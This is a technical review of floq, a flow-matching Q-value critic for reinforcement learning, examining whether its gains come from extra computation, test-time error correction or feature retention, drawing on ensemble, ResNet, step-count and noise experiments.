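An ensemble is the easiest way to use more computation to estimate a Q-value, because its critics can run in parallel. Agrawalla and colleagues trained ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and 8 monolithic critics, each the size of FQL's, and averaged their predictions for both the TD targets and the policy. Larger ensembles did modestly better, but even eight critics did worse than floq with eight steps.

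Agrawalla and colleagues call this comparison compute-matched because both methods evaluate a four-layer network eight times per Q-value. That is true for a single starting value, but floq's targets average over eight starting values, so each target takes 64 evaluations against the ensemble's eight. The extra evaluations probably matter little, because a trained floq critic gives nearly the same result from every starting value. The ensemble also had an advantage, with about eight times as many parameters.

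Averaging reduces critics' independent errors but not the errors they all share, however many critics there are. If eight critics make independent errors with a standard deviation of 8, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 2.8. But these critics learn from the same data and the same averaged targets, so if a target is 10 too high, all eight learn a value that is 10 too high. The experiment is good evidence against parallel computation as the explanation, but it doesn't test depth.

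### Deeper critics

A residual network, or ResNet, is a closer match to floq. It consists of blocks that each add their output to their input,

$$h \leftarrow h + f_i(h),$$

which has the same form as an Euler step. But each block has its own weights and passes on a whole vector of features, where floq passes on a single estimate. The loss also applies only to the ResNet's final output.

Agrawalla and colleagues tested 13 layouts of FQL's critic, with 4 to 32 layers per forward pass, on the default tasks of two hard mazes. The table shows the best success rate at each depth, in percent.

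| Layers per forward pass | HumanoidMaze, large | AntMaze, giant |
|---|---|---|
| 4, without residual blocks (FQL) | 14 | 11 |
| 4, in two residual blocks | 35 | 13 |
| 8 | 46 | 32 |
| 16 | 41 | 46 |
| 32 | 38 | 30 |

No ResNet matched floq, which reached 52% and 86% with its best settings from the main offline comparison. Still, the best ResNet in each maze closed part of the gap between FQL and floq, recovering 32 of 38 points (84%) in the large HumanoidMaze and 35 of 75 points (47%) in the giant AntMaze.

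These shares somewhat overstate the ResNets' performance, because each is the best of 13 noisy results, and a different layout did best in each maze. Four blocks of two layers scored 46% in the large HumanoidMaze but 31% in the giant AntMaze. Two blocks of eight layers scored 26% and 46%, respectively.

Much of the improvement in the large HumanoidMaze didn't require extra layers. Arranging four layers as two residual blocks raised success from 14% to 35%. For the March paper, Agrawalla and colleagues built a monolithic critic from a transformer, and it reached 45% there without flow matching. FQL's plain critic seems unusually weak on this task, so a comparison with it probably overstates what flow matching adds.

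The giant AntMaze is better evidence that floq is more than a deep critic. The ResNets stopped improving beyond 16 layers, and a 32-layer ResNet made of two 16-layer blocks scored 0% in both mazes. Floq's default eight steps also amount to 32 layers, but it reached 70% in the giant AntMaze. It reuses the same four layers at every step, while a 32-layer ResNet needs separate weights for each layer.

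### How many steps floq needs

If computation were all that mattered, more integration steps should help, or at least not hurt. Agrawalla and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps with floq's other settings at their defaults. More steps generally raised success, with large gains in the two hard mazes, and four steps were enough for floq to beat FQL in most environments.

But in the giant AntMaze, four steps worked better than eight or sixteen. Success on the default task was 86% with four steps and 70% with eight. Over all five tasks, it was 51% with four and 36% with eight. Agrawalla and colleagues suspect that too many steps in the target computation lead to overfitting, which often shows up as unstable TD errors during training. They point out that ResNets also get worse when they are very deep, so the problem may lie in TD learning and not in flow matching.

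The number of steps doesn't appear in floq's loss and affects only the values computed from the velocity field. The experiment with fewer steps in the policy update suggested that the number matters mainly when those values are used as TD targets.

In theory, one step should be enough to compute these targets, because floq needs only the mean, and a single full step of an ideal flow gives the mean. With more steps, an ideal flow would also reproduce random variation in the TD target, such as that caused by the choice of next action.

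Extra steps can therefore help only because a real network is imperfect. Its velocity at time 0 will be somewhat wrong, and evaluating the network again at later points may improve the result. This is different from using a larger network, and it is the idea behind Agrawalla and colleagues' own explanation that later steps correct earlier errors.

### Noisy inputs with a single step

To measure how much multiple steps contribute, Agrawalla and colleagues trained a version of floq only at time 0 and ran it for one step. Its network receives a random starting value $z$ and learns to output $y - z$, where $y$ is the TD target.

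Agrawalla and colleagues regard each starting value as an auxiliary task, a side task that researchers add to training because it tends to improve a network's features. They compared the one-step version with FQL and with the best of full floq's results at 4, 8 and 16 steps. The last column below is the one-step version's gain over FQL, divided by full floq's gain over FQL.

| Task | FQL (%) | One step (%) | Full floq (%) | Share of the gain |
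|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanoidMaze, medium | 58 | 94 | 98 | 90% |
| HumanoidMaze, large | 14 | 49 | 56 | 83% |
| AntMaze, giant | 11 | 39 | 86 | 37% |
| Cube, two blocks | 36 | 38 | 72 | 6% |

Averaged over the four tasks, success was 30% for FQL, 55% for the one-step version of floq and 78% for full floq, so one step delivered about half the gain. The results varied widely by task, however. The one-step version nearly matched full floq in the two HumanoidMaze environments but achieved almost nothing on the Cube task.

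The shares depend somewhat on which runs one compares. If full floq used eight steps on every task, the one-step share would be 92% in the large HumanoidMaze and 47% in the giant AntMaze. On the Cube task, the FQL score of 36% matches a run of one million training steps. FQL scored 29% after two million, and using that score would raise the one-step share to 21%. Even so, most of the gain on the Cube task and in the giant AntMaze requires something that the one-step version lacks.

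It lacks both integration over several steps and training at later times. The one-step run in the experiment on $K$ also lacks the integration, but it still trains at all times. Comparing the two would show whether training at later times helps even when the critic never uses the later velocities, but Agrawalla and colleagues don't make this comparison.

It is also unclear why the one-step version does so much better than FQL. The auxiliary tasks are all very similar, since a network that knows $y$ only has to subtract $z$, and learning to do this wouldn't obviously lead to much better features.

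Among other differences, floq's policy learns from a distilled copy of its critic, while FQL's policy learns from the critic directly. If the one-step version also used a distilled copy, some of its gain might come from that. Giving FQL a distilled critic would be a useful control. Noise in the training targets is a less likely explanation, because FQL generally got worse when Agrawalla and colleagues added random noise to its targets.

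The auxiliary tasks may still explain part of the gain. In the March paper, the one-step version also did better than FQL, but worse than full floq, when Agrawalla and colleagues stopped updating the critic's early layers partway through training.

### Predicting the target at every step

In the March paper, Agrawalla and colleagues trained a variant to predict the TD target itself instead of the velocity, which tests both explanations more directly. The variant did no better than a monolithic critic, so extra steps and extra supervision are not enough by themselves. But its network made no use of the interpolant, and someone who believes that computation explains the gain could reply that the extra steps therefore added no useful computation.

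A little algebra shows how complete the waste can be. If the network outputs a prediction $\hat y$ of the target, the matching velocity is $(\hat y - z)/(1-t)$, and the Euler update becomes

$$z \leftarrow z + \frac{\hat y - z}{K-k}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, K-1.$$

With four steps, the estimate moves a quarter of the way to the current prediction, then a third, then half, and then all the way, so the result is the last prediction. The earlier steps can affect it only through the estimate that the network receives as an input. If the network's output doesn't depend on that input, the earlier steps have no effect. When the network predicts velocities instead, the result is the starting value plus the average of all four outputs, so every step contributes.

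The idea for this variant came from image generation, where it works well. In *Back to Basics*, Li and He (2025) argue that an image generator should predict the finished image rather than the noise or the velocity, because natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, while noise fills all of it. A network that predicts the velocity has to retain every detail of the noise, whereas one that predicts the image can discard the noise.

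Li and He illustrated this by embedding two-dimensional data in spaces of 2, 8, 16 and 512 dimensions and training a small network, with 256 units per hidden layer, to generate the data. The version that predicted the data directly kept working as the number of dimensions grew. The other two, which predicted the noise or the velocity, did poorly at 16 dimensions and failed completely at 512.

A Q-value has only one dimension, so a critic can easily keep track of the noise, and Li and He's argument gives no reason to predict the target directly. Direct prediction also has a drawback, because a critic can work out its target from the state and action alone and so can ignore the estimate. An image generator can't ignore its half-finished image, because that image indicates which of many possible images to complete. *Mean Velocity Matching* (2026) argues more generally that in diffusion models,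 neither predicting the data nor predicting the noise is always better, and that the choice depends on how one adds the noise and weights the loss.

### Policies that need only one or two steps

Experiments on flow-matching policies separate the effects of computation and training signal more cleanly. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, studied behaviour cloning, in which a policy learns to copy the actions in a fixed set of demonstrations. On most of 28 benchmarks, an ordinary regression policy did about as well as a flow-matching policy with the same architecture. The exceptions were tasks that require high precision, such as Tool-Hang, where the flow-matching policy succeeded 78% of the time and the regression policy 58%.

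Pan and colleagues then looked for the simplest policy that kept this advantage. Their answer needs only two steps. The network first predicts an action $\hat a_0$ from the observation $o$ alone, then receives a scaled copy of it and predicts again:

$$\hat a_0 = \pi(o,\, 0,\, t=0), \qquad \hat a = \pi(o,\, 0.9\,\hat a_0,\, t=0.9).$$

During training, the second step receives the demonstrated action mixed with a little noise, so the network learns to handle an imperfect first guess. This policy essentially matched the performance of a flow-matching policy with nine steps, even though it did not model the distribution of actions. It also predicted the action itself at both steps, a choice that ruined floq's performance.

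Both the noise and the second step were necessary. A one-step policy with noisy inputs only matched regression, and two-step policies did worse than regression when they had no noise or no supervision for the first step. These results support Agrawalla and colleagues' view that repeated computation helps only with suitable training.

Pan and colleagues' one-step policy failed, whereas floq's one-step version succeeded. Both receive random noise as an input, but the policy predicts the action, so it can ignore the noise, while floq's network has to subtract it. If this explains the difference, predicting velocity helps even without integration. The difference could equally come from the setting, since the policy copies fixed demonstrations and floq's network follows moving targets.

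Pan and colleagues also argue against the idea that more steps make a network more expressive. They prove that if the possible actions form a single peak, an ideal flow-matching policy satisfies

$$\|\nabla_o\, \pi(z,o)\| \le L\,\sqrt{1 + 1/\lambda}.$$

The left side measures how sharply the action can change with the observation, $L$ is the same measure for the velocity field, and $\lambda$ increases as the peak becomes more concentrated. The policy can't be much more sensitive to its input than its velocity field is, however many steps it takes. In their measurements, flow-matching policies were less sensitive than regression policies.

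If the theorem applies to critics, it weakens Agrawalla and colleagues' claim that curved paths increase a critic's capacity. But the limit it sets for critics is loose. For a single target, the ideal velocity $(y-z)/(1-t)$ becomes increasingly sensitive to $y$ towards the end of the flow, so $L$ can be very large.

More recent work shows that large policies often need only one step. In *When One Step Is Enough*, Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026) tested six robot models with 450 million to 4.7 billion parameters, plus a smaller baseline. These models use flow matching with 4 to 10 Euler steps to turn camera images and written instructions into actions. Sujit and colleagues reran the trained models with one step and compared success rates.

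In 23 of 36 comparisons in simulation, the one-step and multi-step versions were equivalent, meaning that a statistical test placed the difference within three percentage points. More steps were clearly better in four comparisons, one step was clearly better in two, and seven were inconclusive. The clear differences came from smaller models, and more steps helped mainly on long tasks. For instance, the smallest model fell from 68% to 54% on a set of long tasks when it used one step. In 4,800 trials with a real robot arm, more steps had no consistent advantage, and one step made the models 1.6 to 4.8 times as fast.

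This experiment removes computation but leaves the training unchanged, since the models had already learned velocities at all times. For large policies, the benefit of flow matching therefore seems to come mostly from training. Using a single step did reduce variety. On a task with 24 possible solutions, one model found 19 with several steps and 8 with one step. We would expect this if a single step moves towards the average, and less variety wouldn't be a drawback for a critic that only has to learn an average.

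### Why critics might need more steps

These results seem to conflict with floq's need for four or more steps. Agrawalla and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Pan and colleagues' demonstrations never change, so the network doesn't have to keep adapting its features. A TD critic has to fit new targets throughout training, and Agrawalla and colleagues argue that integration helps it do so. Pan and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to reinforcement learning.

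Sujit and colleagues provide some indirect support. One of their smaller models needed several steps on long tasks early in training, but by the end one step worked equally well. A critic may never reach this stage if its targets keep changing before it has fitted them. But for the smallest model, the advantage of several steps on long tasks grew during training.

Another possible reason, which doesn't involve features, is that a critic's errors carry over into its later targets, whereas a policy can observe the result of an inaccurate action and adjust. A constant error of $\varepsilon$ per target adds up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, the same expression as in the error bound for FlowCritic. With the discount factor of 0.995 that floq uses in the large HumanoidMaze and the giant AntMaze, an error of 0.1 per target grows to 20. So even a small improvement in accuracy from extra steps could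 matter a lot. This would also explain why the number of steps matters mainly for the targets.

Policies show something similar when they run their network more often. The robot models normally predict several actions at a time and carry out some of them before predicting again. When one of the large models carried out five actions per prediction, it succeeded on 94% of long tasks with either one step or ten. When it predicted again after every action, its success rate fell to 86% with ten steps and 64% with one.

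The two explanations lead to different predictions for steadier targets. If integration helps by letting the critic adapt, it should help much less under SARSA or Monte Carlo regression. If it helps by keeping errors out of the targets, it should still help under SARSA, which also bootstraps, but not under Monte Carlo regression, which doesn't bootstrap. In the March paper, Agrawalla and colleagues found that floq's features differed from FQL's under TD learning but looked similar with either of the steadier targets. This fits the first explanation better, but the comparison covers only features. Measuring success rates for different numbers of integration steps under SARSA would test the explanations more directly.

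## The authors' account, part one: later steps correct earlier errors

In the March paper, Agrawalla and colleagues attribute floq's success to two effects of dense velocity supervision. One involves how the network's features cope with changing targets. The other is test-time recovery, in which later integration steps correct the estimate if an early step goes wrong.

Recovery happens only during training, despite its name, because floq doesn't run its critic when the finished agent acts. Recovery can therefore help only by making the TD targets and the distilled critic's values more accurate.

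### How an error disappears

For a fixed target $y$, the ideal velocity is $(y-z)/(1-t)$, where $z$ is the current value and $t$ is the time. With a target of −80.2, a starting value of −0.2 and four steps, the first velocity is −80. Suppose the network makes an error of +20 and outputs −60 instead. The table compares the resulting path with the error-free path and with a path that has the same error in the last step.

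| Time | No error | Error in first step | Error in last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.25 | −20.2 | −15.2 | −20.2 |
| 0.5 | −40.2 | −36.9 | −40.2 |
| 0.75 | −60.2 | −58.5 | −60.2 |
| 1 | −80.2 | −80.2 | −75.2 |

After the bad first step, the estimate is 5 too high. It must fall by 65 in the remaining three quarters of the time, so the next velocity is −86.7 instead of −80. The error shrinks from 5 to 3.3, then to 1.7, and then to zero. An error in the last step remains because no later step can correct it. A collapsed critic outputs the same velocity whatever the current estimate, so an error of 5 in any step would leave the final value off by 5.

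The correction works only if the later velocities are right. Suppose the network's velocities point to the wrong target, −60.2, at every step. The first velocity is again −60, but so are the later ones, and the estimate ends at −60.2 regardless of the number of steps. All the steps use the same weights, state and action, so an error about the target at one step may well recur at the others.

Later steps don't correct an error in the TD target either. If the target is 20 too high, a well-trained flow leads every starting value to a result with the same error. In their lay summary for ICML, Agrawalla and colleagues write that gradual refinement lets the system "recover from earlier mistakes". This is true of mistakes made while computing a single value, but not of those the critic has learned from its targets.

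### The stability factor

To define recovery, Agrawalla and colleagues compare two runs of the same trained network from the same starting value. One follows the usual Euler steps $\psi^k$. The other adds an error $\xi_k$ to each velocity:

$$\tilde\psi^{k+1} = \tilde\psi^k + \tfrac{1}{K}\big(v_\theta(\tilde\psi^k, \tfrac{k}{K}) + \xi_k\big).$$

The critic shows test-time recovery if the gap between the two final values satisfies

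$$|\tilde\psi^K - \psi^K| \le \beta_K \max_k |\xi_k|,$$

where the stability factor $\beta_K$ is below 1 and decreases as the number of steps grows. A collapsed critic has a factor of 1 for any $K$, because in the worst case all the errors point the same way and add up in full. The ideal field has a factor of $1/K$, since only the last error survives and one step moves the estimate by only $1/K$ of the velocity.

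The stability factor measures how far the errors move the critic from the answer it would have given without them, so a critic with a very small factor can still give an answer far from the true Q-value.

### The conic condition

The ideal field corrects errors because an estimate that is too high gets a lower velocity. Agrawalla and colleagues turn this into what they call the conic condition:

$$\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial z} \le -\frac{c}{1-t}, \qquad 0 < c < 1.$$

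The left side is the slope of the velocity with respect to the current estimate. If $c$ is 0.5, raising the estimate by 1 must lower the velocity by at least 0.5 at time 0 and by at least 2 at time 0.75. The ideal field has a slope of exactly $-1/(1-t)$, so it meets the condition for every allowed $c$. The name comes from the cone-shaped region where the condition must hold, which starts as wide as the noise interval and narrows towards the range of final outputs.

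This use of slopes extends beyond critics. *FréchetFlow* (2026), which applies flow matching to data without ordinary coordinates, bounds its errors with a similar quantity and describes such one-sided bounds as standard in the analysis of differential equations. When the bound is negative, neighbouring paths move closer together, which reduces earlier errors.

To derive the stability factor, let $\delta_k$ be the gap between the two runs after $k$ steps. The gap changes because the two runs have different velocities and because of the new error. The difference in velocity equals the slope at some point between the two estimates, multiplied by $\delta_k$. If the slope is exactly $-c/(1-t)$, then at time $t = k/K$

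$$\delta_{k+1} = \Big(1 - \frac{c}{K-k}\Big)\,\delta_k + \frac{\xi_k}{K}.$$

Each error thus enters with weight $1/K$, and every later step shrinks it. Adding up what remains of all the errors gives

$$\delta_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=0}^{K-1} \xi_j \prod_{m=1}^{K-1-j}\Big(1 - \frac{c}{m}\Big).$$

A product of $M$ such factors shrinks roughly like $M^{-c}$. Summing $K$ of these products gives a total that grows like $K^{1-c}$, and dividing by $K$ leaves

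$$|\delta_K| \le C\,K^{-c} \max_k |\xi_k|,$$

with a constant $C$ that doesn't depend on $K$. The table shows the stability factor for three slopes.

| Steps | Slope 0 (collapsed) | Slope $-0.5/(1-t)$ | Slope $-1/(1-t)$ (ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

The condition doesn't limit how steep the slope can be, and a very steep slope overcorrects. With a slope of $-3/(1-t)$, the last step turns an error of 1 into an error of −2. The printed proof doesn't account for this because it bounds the signed error rather than its size. The theorem's rate probably still holds, because a separate assumption limits the slope's size to $L/(1-t)$, so only the last few steps can overshoot, however large $K$ is. But the constant can grow a lot. With $L = 5$, the last two steps could multiply an earlier error by six. For a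 critic with eight steps, the theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a factor below 1.

### What the theorem assumes

Besides the limit on the slope's size, the theorem needs four things:

- The conic condition holds at every point of the cone.
- The final outputs span a narrower range than the noise interval.
- Near the edges of the cone, the velocity points inwards by some margin.
- The errors are smaller than that margin, so the estimate never leaves the cone.

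The last assumption rules out the example above. If the starting values range from −10 to 0 and the target is −80.2, the interpolants at time 0.25 lie between −27.55 and −20.05. The faulty first step leads to −15.2, outside that range. The formula for the ideal field still works there, but a trained network would have to extrapolate. The network may even have learned something unhelpful, because −15.2 was inside the cone earlier in training, when the target was around −60, and the network learned to move toward −60 from there.

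A starting value of −5, in the middle of the interval, leaves more room for error. The estimate stays inside the cone as long as the first velocity is off by no more than 15 in either direction.

Agrawalla and colleagues accept that the condition may not hold everywhere. They sketch, but don't prove, a version in which it holds with high probability. A few bad regions could in principle ruin the result if most paths passed through them, though the researchers consider this unlikely.

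### Does training produce the condition?

The Bellman equation constrains only where the flow ends and leaves its intermediate times free, as *Retimed Bellman Flows* points out for distributional critics. Any correction of earlier errors by later steps therefore has to come from the flow-matching loss.

Agrawalla and colleagues argue informally that later steps of the flow correct earlier errors. The flow has to carry a wide interval of starting values to a single target, so its paths must draw together. The region that contains the training points narrows in proportion to $1-t$, so the pull toward the target has to strengthen like $1/(1-t)$ to keep the estimates inside it. Because the loss applies at all times and for many starting values, training should leave few places where the paths spread apart.

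This is convincing for a fixed target, where the loss has the ideal field as its minimum. TD targets vary, however. *FlowAWR* (2026), a paper on improving flow models with reinforcement learning, gives the best velocity for that case, which in the notation used here is

$$v(z,t) = \frac{\hat y(z,t) - z}{1-t}.$$

Here $\hat y$ is the average target over all the training lines that pass through the point. The slope is then

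$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial z} = -\frac{1 - \partial \hat y/\partial z}{1-t},$$

so the conic condition holds if raising the estimate by 1 raises the expected target by at most $1-c$. With a fixed target, $\hat y$ doesn't change at all and the correction is as strong as it can be.

In the earlier example of a distributional backup, the targets are −60.4 half the time and −100 otherwise. Late in the flow, a small difference in the estimate determines which target is more likely. The expected target can therefore change by almost 40 across a small range of estimates, and paths on either side of that range move apart. This fits the suggestion by Agrawalla and colleagues that a distributional critic may not benefit from test-time recovery. Floq's averaged targets still vary with the next action and over training, so they may also weaken the correction.

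The March paper doesn't measure the slope, so it doesn't directly show whether trained critics meet the condition. For its backup experiment, it does report how much the output varies with the starting noise, which is indirect evidence. In the large HumanoidMaze, Q-values range from −200 to 0, so the default noise interval has a width of 20 and a variance of about 33. The variance of floq's outputs was 0.2, so the flow had reduced the standard deviation to about 8% of its original value. Eight steps with a slope of exactly $-c/(1-t)$ would produce this reduction if $c$ were about 0.7. The same calculation gives about 0.65 for the medium HumanoidMaze and 0.5 for the Cube task with two blocks.

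So floq's paths draw together strongly on average. This supports the condition but does not prove it, because the figures combine the effect of all the steps and cover only paths that start inside the noise interval. A path that an error has pushed out of the cone could behave differently.

### Early steps with old weights

To test recovery in a trained critic, Agrawalla and colleagues saved a copy of the velocity network after 250,000 gradient steps. They computed values with this old copy for the first part of the integration and with the current network for the rest. If later steps correct earlier ones, the old weights should do little harm as long as enough steps with the current network follow. The table shows the success rate, in percent, for each share of steps that used the old weights.

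| Task | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntSoccer | 45 | 50 | 47 | 46 | 35 |
| HumanoidMaze, medium | 98 | 43 | 63 | 62 | 39 |
| Cube, two blocks | 72 | 84 | 82 | 58 | 64 |

The AntSoccer results fit the account best. Success stayed between 45% and 50% as long as some of the steps used current weights, and fell to 35% when none did. On the Cube task, success held up when 25% or 50% of the steps used stale weights, but it was lower at 75% than at 100%, even though at 100% there were no current steps to correct errors.

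When the critic used only old weights, success fell by 10 points in AntSoccer and 8 on the Cube task. These drops are no larger than the standard deviations in the floq paper, which were 10 and 15 points across three runs on the same tasks. The March paper doesn't give a spread or number of runs for this experiment, so there may have been little error to recover from.

Old weights did serious harm only in the medium HumanoidMaze, where later steps mostly failed to correct the errors. Using old weights for the first quarter of the steps lowered success from 98% to 43%, almost as far as using them throughout did. The floq paper's standard deviation for this task was 1 point, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

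With eight steps, $c = 0.5$, and an old network whose velocities are equally wrong at every step, the theory predicts that using the old network for the first quarter of the steps causes 14% of the error that using it throughout would cause. The share rises to 30% for half the steps and 52% for three quarters. In the medium HumanoidMaze, the corresponding shares of the drop in success were instead 93%, 59% and 61%. Success doesn't have to fall in proportion to the error in the Q-values, but it is hard to see why using the old network for a quarter of the steps would do more harm than using it for half. The old network may have moved the estimates into regions where the current network had no training data.

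The recovery results also don't match floq's advantage over FQL. Floq had no lead in AntSoccer, where recovery looks good, but a large one in the medium HumanoidMaze, where recovery looks poor. Only the Cube task shows both a large lead and apparent recovery.

On the Cube task, success rose from 72% to 84% when a quarter of the steps used old weights. The correction of earlier errors by later steps can explain why old weights do no harm, but not why they would help. If the improvement is real, the old weights may have made the value estimates steadier, much as a slowly updated target network does.

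### Is the monolithic comparison fair?

By contrast, the performance of monolithic critics dropped sharply when Agrawalla and colleagues froze the critics' early layers partway through training. They conclude that monolithic critics lack a comparable way to recover.

The two interventions are quite different. In floq, the early steps used a complete older network that could still produce a reasonable estimate on its own, and the current network kept learning with all its layers. The monolithic critic had to keep learning with most of its layers fixed. The old velocity network came from step 250,000, while the freezing began at step 500,000. Freezing layers tests whether features remain useful, but it provides little evidence about whether one computation can correct another.

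A closer comparison would use a monolithic critic that mixes 75% of its current estimate with 25% of an old one. Without any correction, a stale share of 25% would give the old network the same weight in floq's result. If the mixed critic also kept its success rate, correction would not be needed to explain the AntSoccer and Cube results. The March paper doesn't include this test.

One could also test recovery more directly by adding a known error to one velocity and recording how much of it reaches the final value. This would need no further training and could be repeated at each step and for different numbers of steps. It would measure the stability factor itself, whereas success rates also depend on how the policy learns from the values.

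### Noise in the training targets

In another experiment, Agrawalla and colleagues added noise to the training targets. At each training step, they drew a number uniformly between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, with $\kappa$ set to 0, 4, 8 or 16. The noise averages zero, but a critic may overfit to it and learn wrong values. At the highest setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 9, while the values of successive states in a maze differ by at most 1.

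Floq lost less performance than FQL as the noise increased, and on some tasks it lost none. It also lost less where the two had started at a similar level, as in AntSoccer, so a higher starting score doesn't explain its robustness there. This robustness is useful in itself because real TD targets are noisy too. The results are also more consistent than those of the test with old weights.

However, they are less specific to recovery. If the noise leaves independent errors in floq's eight velocities, those errors partly cancel, as in an ensemble, even if no step corrects another. FQL makes only one prediction, so it lacks this benefit. An ensemble of eight monolithic critics, each trained with its own noise, would show how much averaging alone can achieve.

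The noise also seems to have been added in different places, to the TD target in FQL and to the target velocity in floq. Floq's interpolant had apparently already been computed from the clean target, so floq's inputs contained none of the added noise and the best velocity stayed the same.

Ordinary noise in a TD target, such as noise from a randomly chosen next action, also affects the interpolant. Late in the flow, the interpolant is close to the noisy target, so the network can largely infer the target from it and learn to follow the noise. This weakens the correction for the same reason that a distributional backup does. Adding the noise before forming the interpolant would be a more realistic test.

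Zero-mean noise is also easier to resist than overestimation, which pushes targets in one direction. A flow that fits overestimated targets well reproduces their bias. If recovery protects floq during heavy data reuse, it is probably by limiting random errors in the critic's own computation, which bootstrapping would otherwise pass on to later targets.

### Why more steps can still hurt

If more steps make a critic less sensitive to errors, success should rise with the number of steps. It mostly did, but in the giant AntMaze, floq did better with four steps than with eight or sixteen. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares errors of a fixed maximum size, because the actual errors may grow with the number of steps.

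One reason is that the last of $K$ steps takes place at time $1 - 1/K$, where the ideal slope is $-K$. The network has to learn a slope of −4 there with four steps and −16 with sixteen. With more steps, the estimates it has to distinguish are also closer together. For a noise interval of width 10, the interpolants at the last step span 2.5 with four steps and about 0.6 with sixteen. If the default standard deviation of 16 in floq's histogram encoding is in the same units as the Q-values, two estimates 0.6 apart have almost identical encodings, so the network may have difficulty producing the very different velocities that the correction requires.

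Agrawalla and colleagues suspect overfitting instead. Both could contribute, and measuring the velocity errors near the end of the flow would help distinguish their effects.

### Adding steps after training

Training critics with different numbers of steps is different from giving one trained critic extra steps. Nahim and colleagues describe the number of steps as a controllable compute parameter and credit floq with "test-time compute scaling", meaning that it can improve an estimate by using more computation, without changing its weights. The floq paper also presents extra steps as a way to achieve such scaling.

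Agrawalla and colleagues limit this claim in their conference slides, which list three ways a floq critic might generalise. They answer yes for new state-action pairs and for changes over training time, but no for longer integration ("Longer lengths (no!)"). They explain that they fix the number of steps and train with supervision, and they give no scores for longer integration.

A chemistry model shows how this can happen. In *Equivariant Flow Matching for Electron Density Prediction* (2026), a model trained for two steps had an error of 0.240% with two steps and 0.539% with four. Using sixteen steps didn't reverse the increase. The final phase of training had supervised the network only at the times that a two-step run visits, so it had learned nothing about the times in between.

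Floq trains at all times between 0 and 1, so the same explanation doesn't apply directly. A likelier reason is that its targets depend on the number of steps. If the paths curve, eight steps and sixteen steps give slightly different values. The critic has learned from targets computed with eight steps, and its estimates may be consistent with each other only when it uses eight again.

Groom and colleagues found that adding steps to trained FlowIQN critics did no harm but helped little. The error in the return distribution fell from 18.9 with two steps to 18.6 with eight, and stayed there with more. FlowIQN's sorted pairing is meant to produce nearly straight paths, and the experiment used a fixed policy, so extra steps had little to improve.

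This is compatible with the definition of recovery, because the stability factor compares a disturbed run with an undisturbed run of the same length. Extra steps can make a critic less sensitive to errors while moving its undisturbed answer away from the correct value. This limits the practical benefit of recovery, since adding steps to a trained floq critic doesn't necessarily make its values more accurate.

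### Straight paths and curved ones

The theory is also hard to reconcile with the floq paper, which attributes the benefit of integration to curved paths. The theory's ideal field has straight paths, and it corrects errors better than any field that meets the conic condition less strongly. If a critic needed curved paths to benefit from integration, this field would be a poor model of how floq works.

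The two ideas are consistent if curvature is a sign of correction. In the example with a faulty first step, the velocity changes from −60 to −86.7, so the path bends as it returns to its target. Agrawalla and colleagues saw an early overshoot and later return on a Cube task, which would also bend the path.

On this reading, however, curvature doesn't cause the improvement. A more accurate network would make smaller errors, need less correction and have straighter paths. The floq paper's experiments don't distinguish this reading from the paper's claim that curvature adds capacity. Recovery is the simpler explanation, since it requires only that the velocity depend on the current estimate, as it does in the ideal field, which has no curvature.

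### The analogy with reasoning in language models

In the floq paper, Agrawalla and colleagues speculated that a critic could use extra integration steps for something like the "error correction" and "backtracking" of large language models, which often write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. In the March paper, they compare a new TD target to a new prompt. A network that must answer in one pass has to change its weights for each new target, but one that has learned a general procedure for approaching a target could reuse that procedure. Weight updates would then form a slow outer loop of learning, and integration a fast inner loop.

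They also stress that extra steps help only if training has taught the network to use them. Language models learn this through reinforcement learning on their own reasoning, while floq learns it from supervised velocities. The floq variant that predicted the target at every step supports the point about training, since it used the same integration but gained nothing from it.

The other half of the analogy with chain of thought is weaker. A language model can spend more steps on a hard problem, and can write down intermediate results and use them later. Floq takes the same number of steps for every state and action, and passes only one number from each step to the next. It also fails to generalise to longer runs, where the comparison would matter most in practice. In their slides, Agrawalla and colleagues leave open what exploration within a chain of thought would correspond to in a flow.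 Neither paper tests the analogy.

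## The authors' account, part two: features that survive changing targets

Besides test-time recovery, which concerns errors within the computation of a single value, Agrawalla and colleagues describe an effect that builds up over training, as the critic fits one set of TD targets after another. They argue that a monolithic critic has to rewrite its features for each new set, while floq can absorb part of the change by combining existing features differently during integration. In their conference abstract, they write that this lets critics represent future targets "without overwriting previous features". If so, features that floq learned early in training should still be useful much later.

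### Earlier remedies for worn-out features

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Clare Lyle and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks gradually lose the ability to fit new targets. In 2023 they identified three mechanisms: dead units, growing weights and collapsing features. These don't always occur together, so a network can show problems on one measure but not on another.

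Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues described a more specific problem in 2022, which they called primacy bias. A network overfits to its earliest data and then learns poorly from later data. Their remedy is to reinitialise some of the network's layers at regular intervals but keep the replay buffer, so the agent can relearn from its stored experience. Resets became a popular way to train at high UTD ratios. Dong and colleagues point out in *TQL* that retraining takes a lot of computation, and that an agent that suddenly forgets what it knew may act unsafely. *AltNet* reduces the disruption by keeping several networks and resetting one at a time. New schemes still appear, such as *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026), which is meant for agents that face changing tasks.

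Other remedies keep the numbers inside the network from growing. Layer normalisation rescales each layer's outputs to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and weight normalisation does something similar for the weights. Penalties on large weights also slow their growth, but *AltNet* warns that they can worsen the collapse of features by pulling all weights towards zero. Some newer penalties pull the weights towards freshly initialised values instead. Layer normalisation is now common, and both critics in the March paper use it, so it isn't enough on its own to fix whatever is wrong with FQL's critic.

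Classification losses, such as the histogram loss of Farebrother and colleagues, are another option. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* that the advantage of these losses over squared error on Atari games depended on random noise in the agent's actions. They may therefore help less on tasks where actions have predictable results.

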